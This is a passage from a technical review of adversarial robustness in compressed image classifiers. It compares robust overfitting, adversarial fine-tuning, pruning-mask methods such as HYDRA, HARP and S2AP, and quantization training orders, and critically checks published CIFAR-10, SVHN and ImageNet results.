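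They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, in which the learning rate drops at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%. The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy (PGD) | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
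| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Plotting robust accuracy against the number of epochs, with one curve for training images and one for held-out images, reveals robust overfitting. The two curves separate, usually just after the learning rate drops. The training loss doesn't reveal the problem because it keeps falling.

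Rice and colleagues tried several standard ways to reduce overfitting, including weight penalties, blanking out patches of the images, and blending pairs of images. When they trained to the end, none of these beat stopping early. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with extra unlabeled images, which raised the best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

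Early stopping should not choose the checkpoint by test accuracy, since that leaks information about the test set. Holding out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this choice was enough. For a ResNet-18, the checkpoint that scored best on those images had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the whole run. With 1,000 images and robust accuracy near 50%, the sampling error is about 1.6 points, so this method can detect an eight-point drop but can't reliably rank neighboring epochs. If the dense model was itself robust, its original training must also have excluded the held-out images. Otherwise the network has already been trained to resist attacks on them, and its score will be too high.

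Clean accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing a checkpoint, because it can rise while robustness disappears. This may help explain why Barsbey and colleagues' pruned ResNet18 lost robustness much faster than clean accuracy, even with adversarial fine-tuning. They fine-tuned until convergence on what they call the standard validation set. If that set contains clean images, as it appears to, they may have trained well past the most robust checkpoint.

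Fine-tuning can overfit in the same way if it goes on long enough. In *S2AP*, Piras and colleagues report robust accuracy both before and after their 100 epochs of fine-tuning. The figures below are for robust networks that they pruned with HARP, an existing method that chooses its mask using attacked images:

| Network and dataset | Sparsity | AutoAttack accuracy (8/255) before fine-tuning | After |
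|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 41.7% | 45.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 24.2% | 41.4% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 49.4% | 49.5% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 90% | 49.0% | 40.1% |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 99% | 40.8% | 35.2% |

Fine-tuning restored the robustness of the heavily pruned VGG16, did almost nothing for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and made ResNet18 considerably less robust on SVHN. A wide residual network on SVHN lost 7 to 13 points of robust accuracy at the four sparsities tested. Robust overfitting is a plausible cause, since Rice and colleagues saw a loss of similar size on SVHN, but the drop could also reflect a tradeoff between robustness and clean accuracy. Either way, the network from before fine-tuning is worth including among the candidate checkpoints. Fine-tuning may have little robustness to restore when the mask is good and the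 starting model is robust.

The final check should use the network as it will be deployed. *ARMOR* (2026), a design for recognizing targets in radar images on reconfigurable chips, applies structured pruning, adversarially trains the network for a few epochs at a reduced learning rate, and then quantizes the weights and activations to 8 bits. It measures clean accuracy and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack on a validation set only after quantization.

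### Learning rate, epochs and the case for fine-tuning

If long adversarial training does harm, perhaps most of it is unnecessary. In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) applied ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning to uncompressed networks that had been trained only on ordinary images.

Their "slow start, fast decay" schedule begins with a low learning rate and raises it smoothly over the first few epochs, so that the network can adapt to attacked images without forgetting what it learned from ordinary ones. The rate then falls quickly, before the network overfits. To justify the fast decay, they fine-tuned the same pretrained ResNet-18 under six schedules that halved the learning rate at regular intervals and differed only in the length of the interval. Longer intervals gave higher robust accuracy on the training images but lower clean and robust accuracy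 on the test images.

The evidence for starting with a low learning rate is weaker. Pang and colleagues found that warming up the learning rate changed robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points. But they trained from scratch, so the network had no earlier training to lose, and warm-up could still be useful in fine-tuning.

Jeddi and colleagues reported these results, all under PGD with 20 steps:

| Dataset and budget | Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
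|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training | WideResNet-32-10 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ten epochs of fine-tuning | WideResNet-28-10 | 88.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Adversarial training | WideResNet-28-10 | 62% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Ten epochs of fine-tuning | WideResNet-28-10 | 68.2% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Adversarial training | ResNet50 | 68.0% | 45.0% |
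| ImageNet, 2/255 | Ten epochs of fine-tuning | ResNet50 | 69.5% | 43.0% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scores six points higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues originally reported for adversarial training, but they did not stop early, which makes their result a poor baseline. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from plain adversarial training of a WideResNet-28-10, the same architecture that Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned. Both results come from 20-step PGD attacks, though the attacks may differ in detail. Against this well-run baseline, ten epochs of fine-tuning appear to fall about six points short. That is a respectable result for so little adversarial training, but it doesn't support Jeddi and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning beats full adversarial training.

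Jeddi and colleagues got better results when they fine-tuned a stronger starting network, a ResNet50 whose earlier training had used about a billion extra images. After the same ten epochs on ordinary ImageNet data, it reached 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy. This is encouraging for compression, where the dense model often comes from someone else's expensive training run. On CIFAR-100, they also trained with a perturbation budget of 10/255 while still testing at 8/255, which raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6.

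I would not copy their optimizer without testing it, and the same caution applies to a few other defaults.

They used Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In Pang and colleagues' full-length runs, Adam gave 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 48.5% for plain gradient descent with momentum. The gap may be smaller over ten epochs. A slightly different weight decay can lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ gave better robustness than the smaller values that many papers use. A batch size of 128 worked well. Larger batches need a proportionally larger learning rate. With batches of 512, scaling up the learning rate raised PGD-10 accuracy from 50.7% to 53.4%.

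### Three epochs after compression

In the first version of their study, *Adversarial Fine-tuning of Compressed Neural Networks* (2024), Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues applied adversarial fine-tuning to compressed networks and cut it to three epochs. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and an eight-layer convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grayscale pictures of clothing.

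The experiments used two ways of compressing each network, removing whole filters and rounding to 8 bits (INT8) without retraining. For a fair comparison, the pruned network's sparsity was chosen from values between 10% and 90% so that its clean accuracy after fine-tuning roughly matched that of the INT8 network. The chosen sparsity was 50% for CIFAR-10 and 80% for Fashion-MNIST. The learning rate was 0.1 without momentum for pruned networks and 0.01 with a momentum of 0.9 for quantized ones. A momentum of 0.9 makes the effective step about ten times larger, so the two settings are more similar than their learning rates suggest.

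Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy for the ResNet-18, under PGD with 20 steps at 8/255:

| Compressed network | No fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | Three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, pruned | 86.68% / 0.00% | 89.74% / 0.00% | 81.98% / 56.99% |
| Standard, INT8 | 88.23% / 0.09% | 90.75% / 0.01% | 84.21% / 60.03% |
| Robust, pruned | 74.95% / 35.31% | 89.31% / 3.26% | 83.18% / 57.13% |
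| Robust, INT8 | 85.64% / 58.08% | 90.75% / 3.98% | 84.31% / 57.23% |

Before compression, the robust model had 85.72% clean and 57.22% robust accuracy. Pruning therefore removed 21.91 points of robust accuracy, and adversarial fine-tuning brought back 21.82 of them:

$$\frac{57.13 - 35.31}{57.22 - 35.31} \approx 99.6\%$$

The runs vary by up to about a point, so the decimal place means little. The appendix gives slightly different figures for the dense and fine-tuned networks, which would make the share about 97%. On either figure, the network recovered nearly all the robustness it had lost under this attack. Standard fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 14 points but almost eliminated the robustness that had survived pruning.

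The robust model needed no fine-tuning after rounding to INT8. Its robust accuracy was 58.08%, slightly above the dense model's, and adversarial fine-tuning changed this by less than one percentage point. Standard fine-tuning reduced robust accuracy to 3.98%.

The results for the two standard models are more surprising. They had no robustness before or after compression, yet three epochs of training on attacked images made them about as robust as the models that started out robust. The pruned network reached 56.99% robust accuracy when it came from a standard model and 57.13% when it came from a robust one. If these results replicate, adversarially training the dense model first is unnecessary, at least for robust accuracy.

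Results on Fashion-MNIST were similar at a budget of 0.1. Pruning cut the robust model's robust accuracy from 82.5% to 14.4% and left its clean accuracy close to chance, at 16.7%. Standard fine-tuning restored clean accuracy to 87.7% but robust accuracy only to 16.3%. Adversarial fine-tuning raised robust accuracy to 78.8%, recovering about 95% of the loss from pruning.

As a control on this dataset, Thorsteinsson and colleagues also gave the uncompressed standard model the same three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. It reached 77.5% robust accuracy, compared with 76.7% for the pruned version and 79.4% for the INT8 version. Compression evidently made little difference to how much robustness the network could gain from a short fine-tuning.

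### How far the result holds up

In this first version, the same PGD attack generated the training images and tested robustness. This test is lenient because a network that resists the training attack may not resist others. Thorsteinsson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and name AutoAttack as a next step. Limited testing is common in this area. In their survey of adversarial pruning, Piras and colleagues found only one method, HYDRA, whose developers plotted robust accuracy at several budgets.

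These scores suggest that the attack was mild. Pang and colleagues' carefully tuned ResNet-18 scored 53.6% under PGD-10 with five random restarts, after 110 epochs of adversarial training. A ResNet-18 with half its filters missing is unlikely to be more robust than that after three epochs. Differences in set-up may contribute, but a weaker attack probably explains most of the gap.

For a later revision, the researchers fine-tuned larger networks, a WideResNet-50 and a vision transformer, on six datasets. They tested these with two of AutoAttack's four component attacks. (The ResNet-18 results stayed in the paper with their PGD figures.) Unfortunately, the revision's main table and its appendix disagree. The same standard WideResNet has 86.48% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in one and 68.63% in the other, and many of the robust accuracies differ too. Only conclusions that hold in both tables are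 safe to use:

| WideResNet-50, robust accuracy at 8/255 | Dense, adversarially trained | INT8, three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, main table | 19.99% | 20.77% |
| CIFAR-10, appendix | 15.89% | 17.09% |
| Tiny ImageNet, main table | 0.36% | 0.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet, appendix | 0.22% | 0.25% |

Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. In both tables the fine-tuned network matches or slightly beats the adversarially trained one, so the claim that the two methods are comparable is true, but the adversarially trained networks are very weak baselines. Pang and colleagues' much smaller ResNet-18 reached 48.5% on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack, which is a harder test than two of its components alone. On Tiny ImageNet, the adversarially trained network has essentially no robustness.

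The pruned networks make the weakness of the baseline even clearer. On Tiny ImageNet, a standard WideResNet that lost 80% of its filters and was then trained only on ordinary images had 5.69% robust accuracy in the main table and 2.42% in the appendix. Both figures are several times higher than the baseline's, although this network had never been trained on attacked images. Thorsteinsson and colleagues themselves describe the adversarial training on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as suboptimal.

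The comparison between the two kinds of fine-tuning doesn't depend on the baseline and is much more convincing. On CIFAR-10, in both tables, the INT8 WideResNet went from under 1% robust accuracy before compression to between 17% and 21% after three epochs of fine-tuning on attacked images. The *S2AP* results set a higher target, for a pruned network that started out robust. A ResNet18 with 90% of its weights removed kept about 49% accuracy under the full AutoAttack. Nobody has yet shown that three epochs can bring a compressed standard model to that level.

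## Choosing which weights to prune so that robustness can be recovered

Fine-tuning can adjust only the weights that pruning has kept, so a bad mask limits how much robustness it can restore. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, pruned the same adversarially trained VGG16 with different masks, then gave each pruned network 100 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. The dense network had 82.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 51.9% robust accuracy, under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts at 8/255. Each cell gives clean and then robust accuracy for a pruned network:

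| Choice of mask | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scores, starting from the weights' magnitudes | 80.5% / 49.5% | 73.2% / 41.7% |
| Remove the smallest weights | 78.8% / 47.7% | 63.2% / 34.1% |
| Learned scores, starting from random values | 75.3% / 44.9% | 66.3% / 36.5% |

At 90% sparsity, the best mask beats simple magnitude pruning by only 1.8 points of robust accuracy. At 99% it wins by 7.6.

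A pruning mask can also make recovery impossible. In *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) tested BCS-P, which samples the connections to keep while the network trains. At 99.9% sparsity, it kept two of the 1,728 weights in VGG16's first layer, and the network scored 10%, which is chance. Each of those two weights reads one color value at a time, and later layers can't recover information that the first layer doesn't pass on.

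Less extreme differences between masks can mostly disappear during fine-tuning. In the *S2AP* experiments of Piras and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the robust accuracy of a VGG16 at 99% sparsity from 24.2% to 41.4%, while a counterpart with a better mask rose from 36.4% to 42.0%. The two networks were also fine-tuned slightly differently. A mask's score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how good the finished network will be.

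### Magnitude pruning and ADMM

Magnitude pruning assumes that small weights matter least, which is a less safe assumption for a robust model than for a standard one. *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* compared standard and adversarially trained VGG16 networks and found fewer weights near zero in the adversarially trained ones, so fewer can be removed with little effect. The paper's method shrinks the unwanted weights before deleting them so that the rest of the network can adapt.

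The method uses an optimization procedure called ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers). It keeps two copies of the weights. One copy, $\theta$, trains on attacked images, and the other, $z$, has to be sparse. A third list, $u$, accumulates the differences between them. Each round has three steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_{\theta}\ \Big[\text{robust loss}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta - z + u\|^2\Big]$$

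$$z \leftarrow \text{the } k \text{ largest entries of } \theta + u, \text{ with zeros elsewhere}$$

$$u \leftarrow u + \theta - z$$

The penalty in the first step pulls the trained weights toward the sparse copy, and $\rho$ sets how strongly. Suppose a weight is 0.3, its entry in $u$ is zero, and the second step sets its sparse copy to zero. The difference of 0.3 is added to $u$, so in the next round the penalty pulls the weight harder, toward −0.3 instead of 0. If the robust loss still holds the weight at 0.2, $\theta + u$ rises to 0.5, and the weight may return to the $k$ largest. Weights that the network can do without end up near zero, so deleting them does little damage.

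Changing the second step to keep whole filters gives structured pruning. The paper prunes every layer by the same share.

On MNIST, a small network adversarially trained from scratch reached 11.35% accuracy on both clean and attacked images. A network four times as wide, pruned to the small network's size with ADMM, reached 96.22% on clean images and 89.41% on attacked ones.

### Learning a score for every weight

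ADMM still picks the weights to delete by their magnitude. HYDRA instead gives every weight an importance score and trains the scores on attacked images, while the weights themselves stay frozen:

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta \odot M(s,k),\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i\big)$$

$M(s,k)$ is the mask that keeps the $k$ weights with the highest scores. For each batch, PGD attacks the network as currently pruned, and the loss on the attacked images determines how to update the scores.

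Ordinary gradient descent can't do this, because a small change in a score usually leaves the mask as it was. The true gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. HYDRA uses the straight-through estimator, the same workaround as in quantization-aware training, and treats the derivative of the mask as if it were 1:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} \approx g_j\,\theta_j, \qquad g_j = \frac{\partial L}{\partial(\theta_j m_j)}$$

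The product $g_j\theta_j$ estimates how much the loss would change if weight $j$ went from zero to its trained value. If the estimate is negative, including the weight should lower the loss, so its score rises. Removed weights also get a gradient, so the search can restore them.

Here is one update with a learning rate of 1, where the mask keeps two weights out of three:

| | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C |
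|---|---|---|---|
| Trained value $\theta_j$ | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Score before the update | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Kept before the update | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient $g_j$ | −0.2 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Estimated effect on the loss, $g_j\theta_j$ | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Score after the update | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Kept after the update | Yes | No | Yes |

Weight C replaces B although C is only half as large. The example uses positive scores for simplicity, but HYDRA gives each starting score the sign of its weight and ranks scores by absolute value. In Sehwag and colleagues' experiments, the learned masks also kept many small weights and removed some larger ones.

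The table at the start of this section shows that the starting scores matter a great deal. HYDRA sets them in proportion to the trained weights, so the search starts from the magnitude-pruning mask and improves on it. Five epochs of search gave much of the benefit. With fewer than about 5,000 training images, the search barely improved on magnitude pruning.

Using attacked images to choose a pruning mask can create robustness as well as preserve it. Sehwag and colleagues started with a standard VGG16 that had no robust accuracy under PGD. They searched for a mask that removed half of its weights and, without changing the rest, found a subnetwork with 43.5% robust accuracy. The mask search is in effect a restricted form of adversarial training, which helps explain why fine-tuning sometimes adds little robustness afterward.

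HYDRA also beat ADMM when both started from the same robust VGG16. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA's network had 37.9% robust accuracy under PGD and ADMM's had 34.1%. On MobileNet-v2, which is compact by design, ADMM fell to chance accuracy at 99% sparsity, while HYDRA reached 26.4%.

Other methods calculate the scores instead of learning them. *Masking Adversarial Damage* (MAD, 2022) estimates each weight's importance to robustness from second-order information (how the loss curves as the weights change). In Zhao and Wressnegger's comparison, MAD was about as good as their own method at 90% sparsity but much worse at 99%. However, they could not fully reproduce MAD's published results, so they took its figures from the original paper.

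### Choosing the sparsity of each layer

HYDRA, like ADMM, prunes the same share of weights from every layer, even though layers differ greatly in size. VGG16's first layer has 1,728 weights, while its largest convolutional layers have about 2.4 million each. Pruning 99% of the weights in every layer leaves about 17 in the first layer and 24,000 in each of the largest.

Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARP, learns how much of each layer to keep along with the scores. Layer $l$ keeps a share $a_l$ of its weights, which depends on a trainable number $r_l$:

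$$a_l = a_{\min} + (1-a_{\min})\,\text{sigmoid}(r_l)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The minimum share $a_{\min}$ is a tenth of the target for the whole network, which prevents HARP from emptying a layer. HARP also trains the numbers $r_l$ using the straight-through estimator. A layer's share tends to grow when keeping more of its weights would lower the robust loss.

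Without some counterweight, every layer would simply keep more weights. HARP therefore adds a penalty to the robust loss:

$$\gamma \cdot \max\left(\frac{\text{weights kept}}{\text{weights allowed}} - 1,\ 0\right)$$

If the target is 1% of the weights and the network still keeps 3%, the penalty is $2\gamma$. The penalty is zero at or below the target. HARP starts with a small $\gamma$ and raises it in steps until the network reaches the target, then continues to improve robustness at that size.

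An ablation (an experiment that removes parts of a method) shows what each kind of learning contributes. These are results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255:

| What HARP learns | 99% sparsity, clean / robust | 99.9% sparsity, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Only how many weights each layer keeps | 76.2% / 46.7% | 36.8% / 28.0% |
| Only which weights to keep | 65.1% / 39.8% | 50.3% / 34.0% |
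| Both | 78.5% / 48.7% | 59.1% / 37.4% |

At 99% sparsity, learning how many weights to keep in each layer helped considerably more than learning which weights to keep, but at 99.9%, learning which weights to keep helped more.

LAMP, a rule that takes much less computation, can also set the layer shares. It scores each weight by dividing its square by the sum of the squares of the weights in its layer that are at least as large, then removes the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network. In a layer with weights 3, 2 and 1, the scores are 9/9 = 1, 4/13 ≈ 0.31 and 1/14 ≈ 0.07. The largest weight in each layer always scores 1, so the rule doesn't empty any layer until every layer is down to its largest weight.

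Zhao and Wressnegger used LAMP to set HYDRA's pruning rate for each layer, which raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity from 45.8% to 50.1% under PGD-10. HARP reached 50.4%, so almost all of its advantage over HYDRA came from pruning layers at different rates.

This did not carry over to ImageNet. On a ResNet50 at 90% sparsity, using LAMP's layer shares lowered HYDRA's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 19.8% to 17.0%, while HARP reached 22.6%. HARP keeps more of the weights in the early layers and the last one, which may matter more with 1,000 classes. Even HARP lost a lot of robustness, falling from the dense network's 28.8% to 11.2% at 99% sparsity.

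### Letting removed weights return during training

FlyingBird, a method from *Sparsity Winning Twice*, updates the pruning mask during adversarial training instead of fixing it beforehand. The network is sparse from the start. According to Piras and colleagues' survey of adversarial pruning, FlyingBird from time to time removes the active weights with the smallest magnitudes and restores the same number of removed connections, choosing those with the largest loss gradients. It also adjusts the sparsity of each layer during training.

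In the notation used for HYDRA, FlyingBird ranks the removed connections by $|g_j|$ instead of $g_j\theta_j$. Without a trained dense network, it has no value of $\theta_j$ for a missing connection, so it can only estimate how sensitive the loss is to that connection.

Mistakes in the mask are easier to correct this way, because the weights and the mask adapt to each other. However, FlyingBird needs its own adversarial training run, whereas HYDRA and HARP are designed to prune a dense model that is already robust.

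### The methods under the same attack

The published results for these methods use different attacks, training data and sparsities. In their survey, Piras and colleagues retested them under AutoAttack at 8/255, and trained HYDRA without the extra images that its developers had used. Each cell gives clean and then robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
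|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 79.06% / 44.42% | 80.54% / 43.68% | 79.33% / 42.56% | 71.17% / 37.21% |
| HYDRA | 79.28% / 46.92% | 76.74% / 43.34% | 76.16% / 42.45% | 72.21% / 38.80% |
| MAD | 80.27% / 43.50% | 73.67% / 41.10% | 70.70% / 38.96% | 58.90% / 29.26% |
| HARP | 81.30% / 49.48% | 83.38% / 45.40% | 83.38% / 45.69% | 83.11% / 45.50% |
| FlyingBird | – | 80.69% / 46.49% | 77.42% / 46.10% | 75.40% / 42.02% |

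HARP and FlyingBird are the most robust at every sparsity. They are also the only two of the ten unstructured methods in the benchmark to exceed 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity, on either ResNet-18 or VGG16. Both optimize how many weights each layer keeps, which Piras and colleagues suggest explains their advantage. The benchmark may understate MAD's robustness, because its figures for MAD are about five points below the published CIFAR-10 results.

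The methods start from different dense models, so the table compares whole training procedures and not just masks. At 90% sparsity, ADMM lost 0.7 points of robust accuracy, compared with 3.6 for HYDRA and 4.1 for HARP. HARP finished ahead of ADMM because it started five points higher. At 99%, HARP lost 4.0 points, compared with 7.2 for ADMM and 8.1 for HYDRA. This smaller loss is much better evidence that HARP's masks are good than its lead over ADMM at 90%.

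In HARP's row of the benchmark, pruning appears to have raised clean accuracy by about two points and lowered robust accuracy by about four, almost regardless of sparsity. Training the dense and pruned networks with different losses would produce this pattern. The dense figures are identical to those Zhao and Wressnegger give for their TRADES network. Their network from plain adversarial training had 82.89% clean and 45.30% robust accuracy, which is close to the benchmark's pruned results. If the pruned networks used the plain loss, pruning itself may have barely reduced HARP's accuracy.

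To test whether complicated methods are justified, Piras and colleagues also tried plain magnitude pruning with LAMP setting the sparsity of each layer. At 99% sparsity, adding LAMP raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 from 30.04% to 36.98%, ahead of five of the ten methods in the benchmark, including MAD, and within 0.3 points of ADMM. At 90% the gain was smaller, from 39.69% to 42.19%. Magnitude pruning with LAMP is therefore a sensible baseline for CIFAR-10, and there is little reason to use a new method that can't beat it. Given the ImageNet results for HYDRA, the baseline is worth checking again on larger datasets.

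The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. HARP was the most robust of the top three at small budgets, FlyingBird in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA at large ones.

### Removing filters or single weights

Removing whole filters usually costs more robustness than removing the same share of single weights. The benchmark allows a direct comparison at 90% sparsity, again with clean and then robust accuracy for ResNet-18 under AutoAttack:

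| Method | Single weights | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 80.54% / 43.68% | 70.53% / 37.30% |
| HARP | 83.38% / 45.40% | 77.88% / 41.59% |
| TwinRep | 76.37% / 42.93% | 78.41% / 44.30% |

Filter pruning lowered robust accuracy by 6.4 points more than pruning individual weights did with ADMM, and by 3.8 points more with HARP. A network pruned with HARP was less robust with half of its structures removed (42.73% robust accuracy) than with 90% of its individual weights removed.

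TwinRep is the exception, because it did slightly better at filter pruning than at removing single weights, on both VGG16 and ResNet-18. It represents each weight as the product of two numbers and trains both, which has an effect similar to weight decay and makes many weights small before pruning. Nobody has explained why it does better at filter pruning, but the result shows that filter pruning doesn't have to be much worse than removing single weights. For someone who needs a faster network on ordinary hardware, TwinRep's 44.30% is more useful than HARP's 45.40%.

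Learned importance scores help less when pruning whole filters than when pruning individual weights. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half of VGG16's filters in a single step, HYDRA reached 38.0% robust accuracy under PGD, against 34.7% for magnitude pruning. With 90% removed, the methods reached 16.7% and 16.4% respectively, and clean accuracy was only about 18%. Gradual filter pruning in their earlier study reached 41.6% robust accuracy, although that study tested against a weaker attack. Removing so many filters at once probably does damage that a better choice of filters can't prevent.

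### Masks that are stable under small changes in the scores

When pruning uses learned scores, a tiny change in them can alter the mask. If the lowest-scoring weight kept has a score of 0.501 and the highest-scoring weight removed has 0.499, a shift of just over 0.002 can swap them. With millions of weights, one update can cause many such swaps, and the robust loss may jump.

S2AP, which Piras and colleagues published in October 2025, looks for scores where this matters less. It adds a small perturbation $z$ to the scores and minimizes the loss at the worst perturbation it can find:

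$$\min_{s}\ \max_{\|z_l\|\,\le\,\gamma\|s_l\|}\ \hat{L}\big(\theta \odot M(s+z,\,k)\big)$$

$\hat{L}$ is the loss on attacked images, and $s_l$ and $z_l$ are the scores and their perturbation in layer $l$. The parameter $\gamma$ limits the perturbation to a fraction of the size of the layer's scores, which is 0.001 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

After five epochs of ordinary score learning, S2AP does the following for each batch:

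1. Attack the images with PGD, using the network as currently pruned.
2. Move the scores one step in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink the move in any layer where it exceeds the limit.
3. Compute the gradient at these perturbed scores, and use it to update the scores.
4. Subtract the perturbation again.

After choosing the mask, S2AP applies the same idea to the surviving weights during fine-tuning. It works as an addition to any method that learns scores. These are its results for HARP and HYDRA on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255:

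| Sparsity | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.86% | 50.10% | 47.55% | 48.30% |
| 90% | 49.47% | 50.34% | 46.76% | 47.27% |
| 95% | 48.29% | 49.50% | 42.95% | 44.21% |
| 99% | 42.24% | 42.98% | 36.10% | 37.24% |

S2AP produced small but consistent gains on CIFAR-10, improving robust accuracy in 23 of 24 comparisons across three architectures and four sparsities. Part of this may come from tuning, since Piras and colleagues tried six values of $\gamma$ and kept the one with the highest robust accuracy. The results on SVHN were much more erratic. For a wide residual network pruned with HYDRA, S2AP lowered robust accuracy by 5.1 points at 95% sparsity and raised it by 11.2 at 99%. On ImageNet, it raised HYDRA's robust accuracy at 90% sparsity from 20.1% to 24.2%.

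The stable mask accounts for only part of the improvement. At 90% sparsity, S2AP raised HARP's robust accuracy from 49.42% to 49.60% before fine-tuning, but the gain after fine-tuning was 0.87 points. At 95%, the S2AP mask was worse than HARP's before fine-tuning (48.43% against 49.04%), but the fine-tuned network was better. Perturbing the weights during fine-tuning probably produced most of the gain in these cases. Fine-tuning the original HARP masks in the same way would show whether it did.

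A larger problem is that HARP's results differ between papers by more than S2AP's gain. All of these figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Source of the HARP result | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Wressnegger, with TRADES | – | 45.53% |
| Piras and colleagues, survey | 45.40% | 45.50% |
| Piras and colleagues, *S2AP* | 49.47% | 42.24% |

HARP scores 4.1 points higher in *S2AP* than in the survey at 90% sparsity, but 3.3 points lower at 99%. A different starting model alone would be unlikely to raise the score at one sparsity and lower it at the other. The gap at 99% is especially surprising because HARP's two developers also co-wrote *S2AP*, and both papers used TRADES, with 20 epochs of pruning and 100 of fine-tuning. Random variation between runs can't explain this gap, since each paper reports a standard deviation below 0.2 points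 for the 99% result.

Some detail of the set-up evidently matters more than S2AP does. A comparison within one paper can still show that S2AP helps, because the versions with and without it share the same code and dense model. But ranking methods by figures from different papers makes no sense, and a gain of less than one point may not be reproduced with someone else's training code. Before adopting a more elaborate mask search, it is worth running magnitude pruning with LAMP and HARP from the same dense model, with the same fine-tuning and attack.

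### Newer methods from 2026

*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) also perturbs the weights during training, as S2AP's fine-tuning does. Pruning leaves fewer weights to perturb and can make the step for each one too small. The method corrects this with a factor that depends only on the network's sparsity. It minimizes the loss on ordinary images, so it is only indirectly relevant to adversarial fine-tuning. The same correction could be tried in S2AP, which uses one value of $\gamma$ for all sparsities of a given network and dataset.

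*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) learns masks that help a network generalize to unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches when it has trained on photographs. On two datasets, its networks with 80% of the weights removed resisted one-step and PGD attacks better than a standard dense network at nearly every attack strength. The paper concludes that the sparse networks are intrinsically more resistant to gradient attacks, but the comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the dense baseline had no adversarial training and the sparse networks were also trained with a different objective. A fairer test would use AutoAttack to compare them with an adversarially trained network pruned to the same 80%.

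## Quantized networks: when to fine-tune and what to attack

For a quantized network, which has no mask to choose, the choices that matter are whether to train on attacked inputs before or after rounding, and which version of the network to attack.

### Three orders of work

The simplest order is to train on attacked images at full precision and round at the end, as *ARMOR* does. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) tested this on small networks for microcontrollers, rounded to 8 or 16 bits. Adversarial training moved the images further from the network's decision boundary, and the extra distance remained after rounding. But because training ends before the rounding, the weights can't adapt to the rounding error.

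The second order is to round first and then fine-tune. If the rounded levels are 0.1 apart, an update of 0.01 to a rounded weight would be lost at the next rounding. Training therefore keeps a full-precision copy of each weight and applies updates to the copy, while the network computes with the rounded value. If the copy is 0.43, the network uses 0.4. After three updates of 0.01, the copy is 0.46 and the network uses 0.5. Thorsteinsson and colleagues followed this order in their three-epoch experiments, using floating-point arithmetic for training and integers for the finished network.

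The third order simulates rounding throughout adversarial training, which amounts to QAT on attacked images. If the fine-tuning in the second order also simulates rounding, it differs from the third mainly in being shorter and starting from different weights.

### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator, which HYDRA uses for its masks, treats the derivative of the rounding as 1 instead of 0. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, write it as follows, where $Q$ rounds to the nearest level:

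$$y = x + \text{stopgrad}\big(Q(x) - x\big)$$

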